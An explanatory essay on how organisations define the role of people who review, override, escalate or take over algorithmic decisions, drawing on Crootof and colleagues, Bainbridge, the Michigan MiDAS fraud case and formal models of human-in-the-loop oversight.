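# Defining human roles and designing review, escalation and override in algorithmic decisions

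## How people came to be placed in algorithmic decisions

Banks, hospitals, employers and public agencies use algorithms to help decide who gets a loan, a treatment, an interview or a benefit. An algorithm is a set of instructions that a computer carries out. Some algorithms follow rules that a programmer wrote, and others apply patterns drawn from past cases. Many organisations that use algorithms also appoint a person to check the output.

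People came to be placed in algorithmic decisions for several reasons. Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, survey the legal ones. Some laws require a person. Ben Green, whose work they draw on, collected more than forty policies that prescribe human oversight of government algorithms. Other laws give companies an incentive to include a person. A company that sells software to support doctors' decisions, for instance, can avoid costly regulation if it keeps a doctor involved. Some rules were written before algorithmic decisions were an issue, such as the road traffic conventions of 1949 and 1968, which require every vehicle to have a driver. Professions also defend their own roles, and they can easily present a wish to keep their jobs as a concern about errors. *Humans in the Loop* finds that lawmakers rarely explain what the person is there to do.

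### The basic terms

An algorithmic decision process covers every step of a decision that an organisation makes with an algorithm's help. People choose the question and the data. The algorithm turns the data on one case into a score, a recommendation or a finished decision, and a person or another program acts on it. Whether a person takes part can depend on where the process begins and ends. Crootof and colleagues give the example of a lift. Every passenger takes part if the process includes choosing the floor, but people no longer do if it consists only of moving the lift there.

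A human in the loop is a person who takes part in each individual decision before it takes effect. An overseer monitors a running process and steps in to reduce risk, while most decisions go through without them. Neither term implies that the person is effective. Crootof and colleagues deliberately count people who approve every output without reading it, because laws often put someone into a process without making sure they can do the job.

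Four things that people do in algorithmic decisions are easy to confuse. Review means examining an output in a particular case, as when a loan officer reads an applicant's payslips after a scoring program has recommended a refusal. Override means replacing, changing or stopping the output, as when a bank clerk unblocks a card that the fraud filter has blocked. Escalation means passing a case, or a pattern of cases, to someone with more authority, expertise or time. For example, a recruiter who cannot judge a foreign diploma sends the application to the head of department instead of accepting the screening program's rejection. Handover means that a person takes control from an automated system during a task, as when a car's steering assistant loses the lane markings and the driver has to take the wheel.

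Review and override are separate acts. A reviewer can agree with an output, and a clerk facing an angry customer can override one without reviewing it. Handovers raise timing problems that review, escalation and override mostly do not, because a car keeps moving during a handover, while an escalated application can usually wait a day.

A system can also use deferral, a rule by which it leaves a case to a person instead of deciding it. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which supervises data protection in the European Union's own institutions, gives an example of how this might work in welfare in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). A system that checks eligibility should recognise when the income records in a claim conflict with the declared income, alert an official and, where necessary, pass the claim over. The EDPS warns that a system may register high uncertainty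 and still carry on unless somebody has built a mechanism to stop it.

### Dividing the work by what each does better

The idea that people should supply what machines lack is older than any of these systems. Around 1950, the planners of American air traffic control had to decide how much of it to automate. To help them, Fitts, Henneman and colleagues (1951) compared people with machines in *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System*. They judged people better at detecting faint signals, recognising things under changing conditions, improvising, recalling relevant past experience, exercising judgement and reasoning from particular facts to a general principle. They judged machines faster and more powerful, and better at routine work, calculation, short-term storage and doing several things at once. Engineers came to use the comparison as a method, listing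 a system's functions and giving each one to whichever performs it better. The method was nicknamed MABA-MABA, for "men are better at, machines are better at".

Much of the comparison still holds, though parts are out of date. In 1951 nobody had built a machine that could reason inductively, but a scoring model that learns from past loans now does a version of this. Fitts and colleagues allowed for such changes, writing that they could not foresee what machines people would build.

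Using the comparison to assign jobs is a bigger problem than the comparison itself. The 1951 report advised against letting a machine run everything while a person waits for surprises, although that arrangement can seem to follow if machines are good at routine and people are good at surprises. Citing the list as a reason to add a human checker therefore contradicts the report's own advice. Its ten psychologists urged great caution in assuming that people can monitor complex automatic machines and take over when the machines break down. They observed that people with little to do become bored and inattentive, and sometimes fall asleep. A controller also cannot decide sensibly in an emergency without having followed the traffic for a while beforehand. They recommended that human jobs be active and interesting, and that in general machines should monitor people. The chairman of the committee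 behind the report conceded in his foreword that readers might dispute this, and thought that research could settle it.

### What automation leaves to the person

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) examines in more detail what happens to the operator's job, mainly in industrial process plants, with some examples from aircraft cockpits. Bainbridge, a psychologist, argued that designers may see operators as unreliable and try to remove them, yet leave them every task that the designers cannot think how to automate. Operators end up with an arbitrary collection of tasks and often little support in doing them. Typically they must check that the system works and, if it does not, either call a more experienced operator (now called escalation) or take over themselves (now called accepting a handover).

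Taking over manual control requires skill, and skill fades without use. An experienced operator brings a process to a new level smoothly and with few actions, while a beginner makes it oscillate around the target. Operators who have spent a long time monitoring may have become beginners again. Because they take over when something has gone wrong, they need to be more skilled and less busy than average, but they are unlikely to be either. They also lack a feel for the current state of the plant, which manual operators sometimes acquired by coming into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift. Calling a supervisor does not solve the problem if the supervisor has not practised either.

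Monitoring an automatic system is also hard. Bainbridge cites vigilance experiments in which even highly motivated people could not keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. Some plants made operators keep a log to hold their attention, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Monitoring is also a problem in principle, because the organisation installed the system to do the work better than the operator, then asks the operator to judge whether it is doing the work well. If the two disagree, it is unclear why anyone should prefer the operator, who can at most judge whether the results look acceptable. Bainbridge's last irony is that the most successful automatic systems, which seldom need a person to intervene, may need the greatest investment in operator training.

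Not all of this applies to an office that decides claims or loans. A file does not become unstable as a plant process can, and it can usually wait until the next day. Bainbridge thought that people can be impressive problem solvers when they are not under time pressure. The vigilance experiments tested attention to a source on which little happens, which is not quite the same as working through a stack of files. But the loss of practice applies here well enough. A caseworker who only confirms recommendations stops judging claims from scratch, and a new colleague may never learn how. Bainbridge suspected that the automated plants of her time relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later staff would not have.

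A caseworker may have better grounds than a plant operator for judging an algorithm's decision, because she may have information that the algorithm lacks, such as what a letter in the file means or what the claimant said on the telephone. Her usefulness then depends on having access to such information and being free to act on it. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) argues that the engineers who study people at work tend to treat variation in what people do as a liability and to limit it with training, procedures, design and automation, though few of these remedies would work if people did not vary what they do. Bainbridge had already noticed that plants train operators to follow instructions and then rely on them to provide the intelligence when procedures do not cover an event.

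### The MABA-MABA trap and a proposal

Crootof and colleagues call the underlying mistake the MABA-MABA trap, the belief that adding a person to a machine brings the strengths of both and no new problems. The combination may just as well bring the weaknesses of both. People can slow the algorithm down and their biases can make its decisions less consistent, while its speed can leave them no time to consider the circumstances.

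One of their examples is the self-driving car that returns control to the driver when it meets something unfamiliar. The American road safety regulator found sixteen cases in which Tesla's Autopilot gave up control less than one second before the first impact. Fitts and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers blindfolded pilots in the air, disoriented them, and then showed them their instruments. The pilots took 1.55 seconds on average just to begin a correcting movement. A driver on a motorway is in a different situation, but less than a second clearly leaves little time to take over.

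In 1979, staff at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant took actions that uncovered the reactor core. Their instruments showed a valve as closed when it was open, and none showed whether water covered the core. It makes little sense to attribute the failure to the people or the machine alone, because each was responding to the other.

Mixed systems can still work. Teams of a chess player and a program did better, at least for a time, than either alone. But such results require design, and Crootof and colleagues propose how lawmakers should approach it, starting with the role. Whoever requires a person should state that person's purpose (the article distinguishes nine), because the purpose determines which powers the person needs. For example, someone who corrects errors must be able to change the result, while someone who explains decisions needs to know how the system reached them but doesn't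 need the power to change them.

The next step is to consider the context, including what harm a wrong decision would do, how quickly the decision must be made, which laws already apply, and what this particular person can contribute. A doctor making a diagnosis brings different abilities from someone driving a car. Designers should understand both the role and the context before they design the whole system, including the software, screens, training and surrounding organisation. American railway regulation already does some of this by requiring the designers of systems that stop trains automatically to account for how little information an operator can process at once.

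Crootof and colleagues acknowledge the limits of their models. Railways, nuclear reactors and medical devices are fields where failures kill, with expert agencies and expensive rules that may be too heavy where less is at stake. A company that keeps a person in the process mainly to take the blame is also unlikely to put that in writing, so they suggest fines for those who refuse to clarify the role or misstate it. They base the proposal on legal case studies and lessons from engineering, which are weaker evidence than a trial in which some offices clarify the role and others do not. Still, the EDPS came to much the same view two years later, warning that without clear roles, training and deliberate design, a system that combines people and algorithms may compound the weaknesses of both. The proposal is addressed to lawmakers, but an organisation that appoints a person to check decisions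 has to answer the same questions about that person's role.

### An invented benefits office

A hypothetical office handles 10,000 claims a month, and its algorithm recommends stopping 500 payments. Of these recommendations, 400 are right and 100 are wrong, but nobody in the office knows which. The staff can carefully review 300 files a month.

The algorithm recommends a stop in one claim out of twenty, and one recommendation in five is wrong. Even caseworkers who never made a mistake would have time to review only 300 of the 500 recommended stops properly. If they pick the 300 at random, they will find about 60 of the wrong stops on average, and the other 40 or so claimants will lose their payments without a review. If they instead go through all 500 in the same working hours, each file gets three fifths of the time that a careful review takes. A caseworker who agrees with every recommendation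 will be right four times out of five, and may well feel that she is doing the job. These figures leave out the 9,500 claims that the algorithm lets through, some of which it may have wrongly decided in the claimant's favour.

A caseworker reviews a recommendation when she opens one of the 500 files and examines it. She overrides the algorithm if she keeps the payment going. She escalates when the case depends on a legal point she cannot settle, or when she sees the same mistake in a dozen files and reports it to her manager. Handover rarely arises in a monthly batch of files, but it would if the office also ran an automated telephone line and a caseworker had to take over a call halfway through.

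The office has told its caseworkers to "check the algorithm". It has not told them what the check is for.

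## What the person is there to achieve

Crootof and colleagues list nine purposes that a person in an algorithmic decision can serve, only some of which aim at better decisions. They do not claim that the list is complete, and they note that one person often serves several purposes at once. A caseworker told to "check the algorithm" might think her job is to find payments that were wrongly stopped, or to tell claimants why their money has stopped. She might also suspect that the office only wants a signature on the file in case someone complains.

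### The nine purposes

The most familiar purpose is correction. A person can correct errors, as when a caseworker notices that a benefits program has counted a one-off payment as monthly income. A person can also correct a result that would be right for most people but is wrong for this one. Crootof and colleagues imagine a program that estimates the risk of a medical treatment on the assumption that the hospital can give a blood transfusion if necessary. A doctor who knows that the patient is a Jehovah's Witness and refuses transfusions should adjust the estimate. Solove and Matsumi (2024) argue that automated decisions often rely too much on what a computer can quantify and leave out the rest, which changes the nature of the decision. But if a person adjusts every case, the organisation loses one of the main attractions of an algorithm, which is that it treats like cases alike.

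The last form of correction deals with bias. Results may fit the data and still reflect an unfair pattern. Facial recognition programs, for example, have made more mistakes with Black women than with White men. Crootof and colleagues think concern about unequal treatment may have led lawmakers in the European Union and Colorado to want a person to verify matches.

Resilience means keeping a malfunction from becoming a disaster. A pilot who can take over when the autopilot puts the plane into a nosedive serves this purpose, as does an operator who can shut down the whole system.

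Justification means giving reasons. A prisoner who is refused parole needs to know why, so that he can decide whether to accept the decision or contest it. Some algorithms are too complex even for their designers to explain. A person can always offer reasons, but if she does not know how the algorithm reached its result, she is making them up afterwards. Her listeners may not notice, because people seem to have an illusion of understanding human decisions better than algorithmic ones, as Bonezzi, Ostinelli and Melzner (2022) suggest in *The Human Black-Box*. Crootof and colleagues also cite a study by Kirsten Martin and Ari Waldman in which people saw legal decisions as less legitimate the more AI contributed to them. The source of the data affected their views far more than who or what made the decision.

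Dignity is harder to define. Some Europeans describe a human decision-maker as a fundamental right, on the grounds that a machine reduces people to their data when it decides something important about them. The strong version of this argument treats a human's presence as itself a form of respect, which is awkward because an official who approves everything might satisfy it. In the weaker version, which Crootof and colleagues find easier to accept, the official shows respect by doing something useful, such as listening to the claimant's circumstances or letting the claimant contest the result.

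Accountability means somebody answers for the outcome. A doctor can fairly be held responsible if she treats a program's output as advice and has the power, information, judgement and time to decide for herself. If she lacks these, she may be a moral crumple zone, a person blamed for a system's failure despite having had little control over it.

A person in a stand-in role shows that the authorities have done something about automation, whether or not she does anything herself. Crootof and colleagues suspect that many people now involved in algorithmic decisions serve this purpose, and compare them to ceremonial royalty. A person can also be there to add friction, which means slowing the process down. If a person had to approve every trade, for example, high-frequency trading programs would lose much of their speed advantage.

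Keeping a person involved in order to preserve jobs serves the worker more than the people the decision affects. The American Medical Association prefers the term "augmented intelligence" to "artificial intelligence", which emphasises that programs assist doctors and do not replace them. The legal scholar Frank Pasquale openly defends preserving jobs. He argues that meaningful work matters to people's self-worth and to how communities are governed, and that wages pay for the consumption the economy depends on.

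Finally, a person can be the interface between the system and its users. For example, a tax adviser types a client's figures into a program and explains the result in ordinary language. She may have no part in the decision.

Crootof and colleagues state what ability a person needs for error correction, justification and accountability. The other entries below are inferences from how they describe each purpose.

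| Purpose | What the person must be able to do | What counts as failure |
|---|---|---|
| Correcting errors | Check the facts and change the result | Wrong results go through, or she changes right ones |
| Correcting poor fit | Learn the circumstances and depart from the usual result | An unusual case gets the standard treatment |
| Correcting bias | Compare results across groups and change them | One group keeps getting worse results, or she adds a bias of her own |
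| Resilience | Notice a malfunction, then stop the system or do its work | The malfunction continues and nobody can take over |
| Justification | Find out how the system reached its result and explain it | The reasons she gives are not the real ones |
| Dignity | Hear the affected person and respond | The hearing is a formality |
| Accountability | Make the final decision with enough information and time | The blame falls on someone who could not have prevented the harm |
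| Standing in | Be present | The public relies on a check that nobody carries out |
| Friction | Delay the decision | She approves outputs as fast as they arrive |
| Preserving jobs | Hold a paid position | The position disappears |
| Interface | Work the system and translate for its users | Users misunderstand the result, or who decided it |

### Why purpose settles power

A caseworker in the benefits office can correct a wrongly stopped payment only if she has the power to restore it. Noticing the error and explaining it to the claimant is not enough. If the office mainly wants claimants to understand its decisions, she needs to see which records the algorithm used and how they affected the decision. She does not need the power to restore payments for this, but she should know who has it.

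The required powers also differ in scale. Correcting an error requires authority over one file. Resilience requires authority over the whole batch, because a caseworker who finds that a faulty data import has caused half of this month's stops must be able to hold all 500 stops. Addressing bias requires figures for all the claims as well as authority over them, because bias may not be visible in any single file. A caseworker who reads one claim at a time cannot see that the algorithm stops payments to one group twice as often as to another.

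Purpose also affects how the office should use its 300 careful reviews. If the purpose is to correct errors, it should review the 300 files most likely to be wrong, because time spent on the 400 correct stops is wasted. If the purpose is to justify decisions, all 500 claimants need reasons, including the 400 whose payments the office was right to stop. Reviewing 300 files at random would find about 60 of the 100 wrong stops but would give no reasons to the 200 claimants whose files nobody opened. Crootof and colleagues make the general point that nobody can tell whether a person improves a system without knowing what she is there to do.

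### Michigan's fraud system

From October 2013 to August 2015, Michigan's unemployment agency used a program called MiDAS (Michigan Integrated Data Automated System) to find fraud and impose penalties. Crootof and colleagues describe how it worked without anyone to correct its errors. MiDAS flagged a claimant and sent a questionnaire to a mailbox that claimants often did not check. If the claimant did not answer, it began taking money from their wages and tax refunds. Northern Express describes a woman whose part-time job paid her every two weeks. She reported half of each payment as her weekly income, while her employer reported what she actually earned each week. MiDAS treated the mismatch as fraud, and it took her a year and a half to clear her name.

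The agency later re-examined 62,784 cases in which it had imposed a fraud penalty and the claimant had not appealed, and published the results in *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017). MiDAS alone had decided 40,195 of these cases, and the agency reversed 85% of those fraud findings. MiDAS had opened the other 22,589 cases and an investigator had then worked on them, and the agency reversed 44% of those findings.

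Other error rates for MiDAS count different things. Crootof and colleagues compare the 44% with a rate of 93% for the program alone, but the 93% comes from an earlier review of only some of the cases, reported in Michigan Public's *State review* (2016). Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims* (2017) gives the underlying numbers, 20,965 wrong findings out of 22,427. The fair comparison is between 85% and 44%, since both come from the completed review. Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) gives another figure, 92%, which it attributes to the state auditor. This is the share of appeals in which the fraud finding was not upheld. People who appeal probably have better cases than people who do not, and judges also sided with the agency in only 21% of the appeals that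 had nothing to do with fraud, according to FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016).

The difference between 85% and 44% is large, but it does not measure what the investigators contributed. The investigators may have received a different mix of cases, because nobody assigned them at random. The agency was also judging its own past work. *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) reports that the agency had reviewed more than 20,000 of the computer-only cases in 2016 and was working on those involving staff in 2017, so its standards may have changed between the two reviews.

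The figures also cover only cases that ended in a penalty, so they leave out any that an investigator cleared at the time. Suppose the investigators had received the same mix of cases as the computer, with 85 wrong accusations in every 100. To end up with 44% wrong, they would have had to clear about 73 of the 85, or more if they also cleared some real fraudsters. That would make them rather good at the job. But if their cases were stronger from the start, they may have cleared hardly any. The two percentages fit either account, and neither measures the fraud that MiDAS missed.

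In most of the reversed cases, the agency considered the fraud finding wrong because the claimant had not intended to cheat, even though he had received money he was not entitled to. A program that compares wage records can detect an overpayment but is poorly suited to judging intent. In *UIA reviewing remaining cases of potential fraud identified by computer* (2017), the agency said that the staffed cases included contact with the claimant. If the investigators did better, this contact is a plausible reason.

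So MiDAS is strong evidence against letting that program accuse people on its own, but only weak evidence that adding a person solves the problem. The review overturned nearly 10,000 penalties in cases that had involved an investigator. Government Technology reported that the trouble may have begun when the agency moved data from its 30-year-old mainframe, though officials would neither confirm nor deny this. An investigator who relies on corrupted records will repeat the error. Staff have decided every fraud case since August 2015, but in 2021 a lawyer told Bridge Michigan that people still called him every day with similar problems.

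### Conflicts and disguises

Sometimes an organisation has to give up one purpose to achieve another. Crootof and colleagues suppose that an algorithm could predict more accurately than a judge which offenders will commit another crime. They stress that this is a very big "if", but think that dignity and the need for reasons might still justify leaving sentencing to the judge. They call it debatable to sacrifice accuracy for dignity, and probably wrong to sacrifice it to have someone to blame. Dignity counts for much less where no person is the subject of the decision, as when an air defence system shoots down a missile. In a benefits office it counts on both sides, because if caseworkers made more mistakes than the algorithm, insisting on a human decision would cost some claimants their rent money, and that would harm their dignity too.

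Protecting jobs can also conflict with accuracy, which is easy to miss when a profession defends its jobs as a way to correct errors. Often the jobs do both, since a doctor who wants to keep her job may also catch mistakes. Crootof and colleagues object to presenting job protection as error correction because it narrows the options. A lawmaker worried about errors could require a better algorithm instead of a person, but this option gets overlooked when the profession's real worry is employment. They would rather have an open debate about what the jobs are worth. Keeping drivers in lorries, for example, protects their livelihoods but could mean more accidents and more expensive freight. One way to test the claim of error correction would be to ask the profession what evidence would persuade it that the person is no longer necessary.

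Brennan-Marquez, Levy and Susser (2019), in *Strange Loops*, examine another misleading arrangement, in which a person appears to decide but cannot. They count someone as in the loop only if she has meaningful influence over particular cases, a stricter test than Crootof and colleagues apply. In their example, a clerk at an American vehicle registration office tells a driver who has his insurance card on his phone that the rules require a paper one. He argues because he is dealing with a person. The clerk agrees that the rule is silly but says she has no authority to make an exception.

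There are good reasons to keep such a clerk. A human face can make an unfamiliar system easier to use, much as the artificial shutter sound does for phone cameras. Many people also feel that a human should deliver very bad news, even if a machine produced it. But the driver has wasted his argument on someone who could not act on it, and he may go home without learning who could. The public also loses the chance to discuss whether it wants the decision automated, because it does not realise that it already has been.

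Some systems presented as automated also rely on people. Google presented its telephone assistant Duplex as an automated system, then told the *New York Times* that a human had started about a quarter of the calls. People who believe a machine made a decision will complain about the machine, even when the staff behind it are at fault.

The remedy for the clerk depends on what her office wants. If it is content with automation, it can tell drivers that she only passes on the result. If it wants human judgement, it has to give her some discretion, which costs money and may undo the savings that led it to automate. *Strange Loops* also allows for a third case, in which the human appearance is worth keeping for its own sake, as with a care robot whose patients find a human manner comforting. Keeping it seems hard to defend for a clerk whose visitors have come to argue.

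### When managers and caseworkers want different things

A person with real power to decide may use it for purposes her employer did not intend. Tschiatschek, Stamboliev and colleagues (2024) describe this problem in *Challenging the Human-in-the-loop in Algorithmic Decision-making* by distinguishing two roles. A strategic decision-maker chooses the algorithm and the social goals it should serve, while a practical decision-maker sees the individual cases and makes the final decision on each. In their example, an employment service uses an algorithm to predict who will find work and recommend who should get a training course. The ministry wants to reduce unemployment and perhaps also improve the position of certain groups. The caseworker in a local office knows things about the job seeker that the algorithm does not, and has her own views.

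The analysis treats social goals as statistics, such as the change in women's unemployment. For an algorithm A, the ministry's overall score is

F(A) = g(A) + w₁ρ₁(A) + w₂ρ₂(A) + …

Here g is the main objective, each ρ is a statistic the ministry cares about, and each w is the weight it gives that statistic. The ministry picks the algorithm with the highest score. If caseworkers can change any recommendation, the ministry can't tell from the score what will happen.

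Tschiatschek and colleagues also prove that a ministry that ignores caseworkers' changes can still pick the wrong algorithm, even when caseworkers may alter only a small share of the recommendations. Suppose, with invented numbers, that algorithm A would score 10 and algorithm B would score 9 if caseworkers changed nothing. The changes they are allowed to make could lower A's score to 6 but B's only to 8. A ministry that ignores these changes will choose A and may end up with 6. A cautious ministry would compare the worst results and choose B.

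Tschiatschek and colleagues ran their experiments on 506 records of house prices around Boston, without caseworkers. They trained a program to sort the houses into expensive and cheap, with penalties if the results depended too much on the share of Black residents or on the property tax rate. Many different weights for the two penalties produced decisions that differed in no more than 1% of cases. The researchers conclude that someone allowed to change 1% of the decisions can replace the manager's priorities with their own. One could equally conclude that the priorities made little difference here, since 1% of 506 is about five decisions.

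Another of their experiments is more troubling because it shows that a person's different purposes can conflict. They corrected a growing share of the program's decisions to match the true price category, as an expert who only cared about errors might do. The more they corrected, the worse the results became on the two fairness measures, because the past prices contained the bias. A caseworker who corrects errors can therefore undo a bias correction that her managers built into the algorithm, without knowing it was there.

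The third experiment splits the records into two populations, as if separate local offices handled them. When each office pursued the manager's goals for its own population, one fairness measure improved and the other got worse, compared with a single policy for everyone. This is weak evidence, because the differences are not much larger than their margins of error and the central policy was right only 45% of the time, about as often as a coin flip. But even without the experiment, it follows that if a ministry wants equal treatment across the whole country, a local office cannot tell from its own files whether it is helping.

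Tschiatschek and colleagues recommend that managers state their goals, set clear limits on what caseworkers may change, and investigate why someone often departs from the algorithm. They also recommend giving caseworkers up-to-date figures on decisions made elsewhere. This advice assumes that the managers' goals should prevail, which is reasonable if a parliament chose them. But an investigator in Michigan who kept clearing people accused through MiDAS would have departed from the algorithm very often, and would usually have been right.

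### Plural and misstated purposes

One objection to requiring organisations to state the person's purpose is that there is usually more than one. A judge who uses a risk score, for example, corrects it, gives reasons, answers for the sentence and slows the process down. Crootof and colleagues accept this, but reply that having several purposes makes stating them more useful, because people can then argue about which should come first. Lawmakers can often infer the purposes, too. The 2021 draft of the European Union's AI Act required human oversight in order to reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. Crootof and colleagues infer from this that the person was meant both to correct errors and to protect dignity, but it remains unclear which should take priority when the two conflict. If purposes are listed without being ranked, the caseworker has to decide which comes first, and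 may not realise that she has a choice.

The other objection is that organisations will misstate the person's purpose. Besides fines, Crootof and colleagues suggest that courts could presume bad faith where a company has described the role inaccurately. They also suggest that a company that defends its description well could face less scrutiny. One risk is that a company with good lawyers might earn this with a well-written document.

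Even so, a false statement is easier to challenge than silence. If the benefits office says its caseworkers correct errors, an auditor can check whether they can restore a payment, how often they do, and how many payments are still wrongly stopped in a sample of files they approved. A caseworker who can't restore payments is plainly there for some other reason. Job protection is harder to detect, because a skilled caseworker with full powers looks the same whether the office keeps her to correct errors or to satisfy the union. An auditor could tell the difference only if the audit showed that she made the decisions worse and the office kept her anyway.

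## Whether the person decides, approves or supervises

Two benefits offices can each appoint a caseworker to find payments that the algorithm would wrongly stop, yet give the caseworker different roles. In one office, a payment stops only after the caseworker signs. In the other, it stops on Friday unless the caseworker objects. If the caseworker is ill for a week, the first office stops no payments, while the second stops every payment the algorithm selected.

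### A necessary link or a possible correction

*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) bases its account of human involvement on whether a process can produce a decision without the person. Her role is constitutive if it cannot. Her role is corrective if the process produces decisions by default, but she can prevent, change or override them. The paper compares the person in a constitutive role to a gate and the person in a corrective role to a switch.

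The gate is their version of the human in the loop, and it requires more than having a person take part in each decision before it takes effect. A caseworker who reads every file before the decisions take effect on Friday takes part in every decision. But if the office treats her silence as consent, her role is corrective, because each decision takes effect unless she objects.

The test applies to the process as a whole. When a corrective caseworker saves a payment by objecting, her objection is necessary for that result, but the other payments would still have stopped without her. The answer can also differ between processes in the same system. Baum and Laux describe a car that asks the driver to confirm each lane change, picks its own route unless she overrides it, and brakes in an emergency faster than she could react. The driver is necessary for the lane changes and corrective for the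 route. She can influence the braking only beforehand, for instance by adjusting its sensitivity.

Corrections can therefore come at different times. Someone who watches the system live can change the decision it is making, while someone who reads the logs every week can only change later decisions. A person can also set limits in advance and revise them as results come in. Baum and Laux count this as correction, not merely design, because the system is already in use and the person keeps adjusting it to a particular setting. These categories fit cars better than offices, because a caseworker who finds a wrongly stopped payment in last week's log can still repay the money, although the claimant may have missed his rent by then.

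### Why clicking "approve" is not oversight

Baum and Laux define an overseer as someone who is systematically prepared for the job and in a position to consciously monitor the system and intervene when necessary, to substantially reduce the risks the AI creates. They admit that nobody has settled how much reduction is enough.

An employee who has to click "approve" on every decision is a necessary part of the process, but she is not an overseer if she clicks without judging anything, because she then monitors nothing and reduces no risk. A well-prepared supervisor who steps in twice a month may protect people better. The distinction matters in European law because how data protection rules apply depends on whether a person took part in the decision, while the AI Act requires that people can oversee a high-risk system effectively.

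Baum and Laux also make a stronger claim, that an overseer as such is never a necessary link. The clicking example doesn't establish this, because it shows only that a signature is not enough for oversight. A caseworker who must sign every stop, reads every file and refuses the bad ones is surely reducing risk. Baum and Laux can accommodate her by saying that she holds two roles at once. That is a little cumbersome, but it draws attention to a distinction offices overlook, between processing files and watching for a fault in the system, which are different jobs and take separate time. Their account is a conceptual proposal that doesn't rest on an experiment or a systematic literature review, so its value depends on whether distinctions like this one are useful.

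### A radiologist with both jobs

In one example, a program marks likely abnormalities on mammograms. A radiologist examines the image, considers the patient's history and decides whether to recommend further tests. She is a necessary link because there is no recommendation without her. She also corrects the program when she dismisses a harmless spot it marked or finds a tumour it missed.

When a radiologist corrects a program's marks on a patient's images, the corrections are part of making the decision about that patient. With respect to the marks alone, her role is corrective, because the program produces them without her and she can overrule them. Neither role makes her an overseer. To oversee the program, she would need to know, for example, how often it misses tumours in dense tissue, and she would need a way to get it withdrawn if it became unreliable. A radiologist who corrects a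 hundred marks a week but never sees the totals has neither that knowledge nor that power.

One person can hold both roles, but it is awkward. Using the program every day makes a person familiar with it but may take away the distance needed to judge it. Baum and Laux distinguish between people who form their own judgement alongside a system and people whose judgement depends on how the system represents the case. They describe an intensive care clinician who has worked with an early-warning system for so long that she has absorbed its criteria for which patients are in danger. She can override an alarm and still be judging by the system's standards. A radiologist who has spent years looking at marked images could end up in the same position.

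Hospitals often have nobody but the radiologist to oversee the program day to day. Baum and Laux suggest that someone independent should then review patterns across many patients, and that the system should show the radiologist where her judgement differs from an independent benchmark. They acknowledge that these measures don't remove the tension.

### What the program does with the answer

*Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) examines how far a person's answer can change what a program produces. It borrows the oracle machine from computability theory, the branch of mathematics that studies what machines can calculate. An oracle machine is a program that can pause, put a question to an outside source (the oracle) and continue with the answer. Here the oracle is a person, who may be wrong or inconsistent and may change her mind over time.

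A question counts as a real query only if the answer can change which path the program takes, and those paths can still lead to more than one output. The person can always halt the program, but halting does not count as a possible result because it produces no output.

Chiodo and colleagues distinguish three set-ups, which they illustrate with a route planner. In trivial monitoring, the program makes no real queries. The planner shows one route, and the driver takes it or ignores it. In endpoint action, the program makes one real query, at the end, and the answer is the output. The planner offers a fast route, an economical one and one with plenty of fuel stations, and the driver picks. In involved interaction, the program makes several real queries, and their number need not be fixed in advance. The driver types that she wants to visit her sibling, and the planner prompts her for when she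 is travelling and what she needs to bring. Each answer affects the next question, and the planner may eventually recommend the train.

Let x be the data on a case and f the function that maps each question to the person's answer.

- **Trivial monitoring:** the output is g(x). Here g is a total function, which means that it gives a result for every input, and f does not appear in it. The person can only replace g(x) with no result.
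- **Endpoint action:** the output is f(h(x)), where h is the program's own calculation. This is a many-one reduction: the program turns the whole problem into one question and returns the answer unchanged.
- **Involved interaction:** the program computes a question q₁ = h₁(x) and receives a₁ = f(q₁). It then computes q₂ = h₂(x, a₁), receives a₂ = f(q₂), and continues until it can calculate an output from x and the answers. This is a Turing reduction, which lets a program consult the oracle repeatedly and calculate in between.

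Every many-one reduction is also a Turing reduction, so Chiodo and colleagues reserve the term "involved interaction" for cases that a single final question could not handle. This distinction does not account for human limits. Mathematically, a program that asks twenty yes-or-no questions from a fixed list is nearly equivalent to one that asks a single question with 2²⁰ possible answers, but a person who can manage twenty questions cannot manage a choice among 1,048,576 options.

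### What each set-up can correct

Someone in trivial monitoring can block a bad result but cannot replace it with a good one. For example, a driver can refuse a route that crosses a closed bridge, but she cannot make the route planner find another.

With endpoint action, she can supply a different result, but she is limited because her judgement f works on h(x), the program's output, and not on x. If that output includes a risk score but omits the employer's letter, she decides without the letter unless she can find it elsewhere.

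Involved interaction lets her correct a premise before the program builds on it. Chiodo and colleagues imagine a lending program that prompts her to say whether the applicant's postcode is relevant, or what could make up for a missing credit history. She still cannot see the calculations between prompts, and she depends on the prompts to cover the right things. They regard involved interaction as the set-up with the most potential for safety, and endpoint action as the minimum where the stakes are high. They base this on what a person could do in principle, and did not test whether people in involved interaction make better decisions.

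It is also hard to verify which set-up an organisation has. Anyone can see that a person is present, but an auditor would have to show that the program always requires meaningful input from her. A developer could have the program request the answer to one plus one, or request her judgement and then ignore it. The person's own behaviour can also undo the set-up. If a bank clerk grants every loan above a certain score and refuses every loan below it, she is applying a rule that the program could apply itself, and her role has changed from endpoint action back to trivial monitoring. Chiodo and colleagues interpret the European Court of Justice's 2023 ruling on the German credit scorer SCHUFA in this way.

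### How the set-ups fail

Chiodo and colleagues sort failures by whether they arise in the machine, the workflow, the interface between person and machine, the person, or outside circumstances such as laws and a poor safety culture. The categories come largely from one author's ethics consultations with more than 25 AI start-ups between 2020 and 2022. In these consultations, developers repeatedly said that a problem was human error and therefore not their responsibility. The list is useful for finding causes that such developers overlook, but it does not show how common each cause is.

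Trivial monitoring is especially prone to human failures, such as fatigue, automation bias (accepting an automated output without enough checking) or a lack of courage to halt the process. Endpoint action depends on a single moment, so an unclear message or too little time can ruin the decision.

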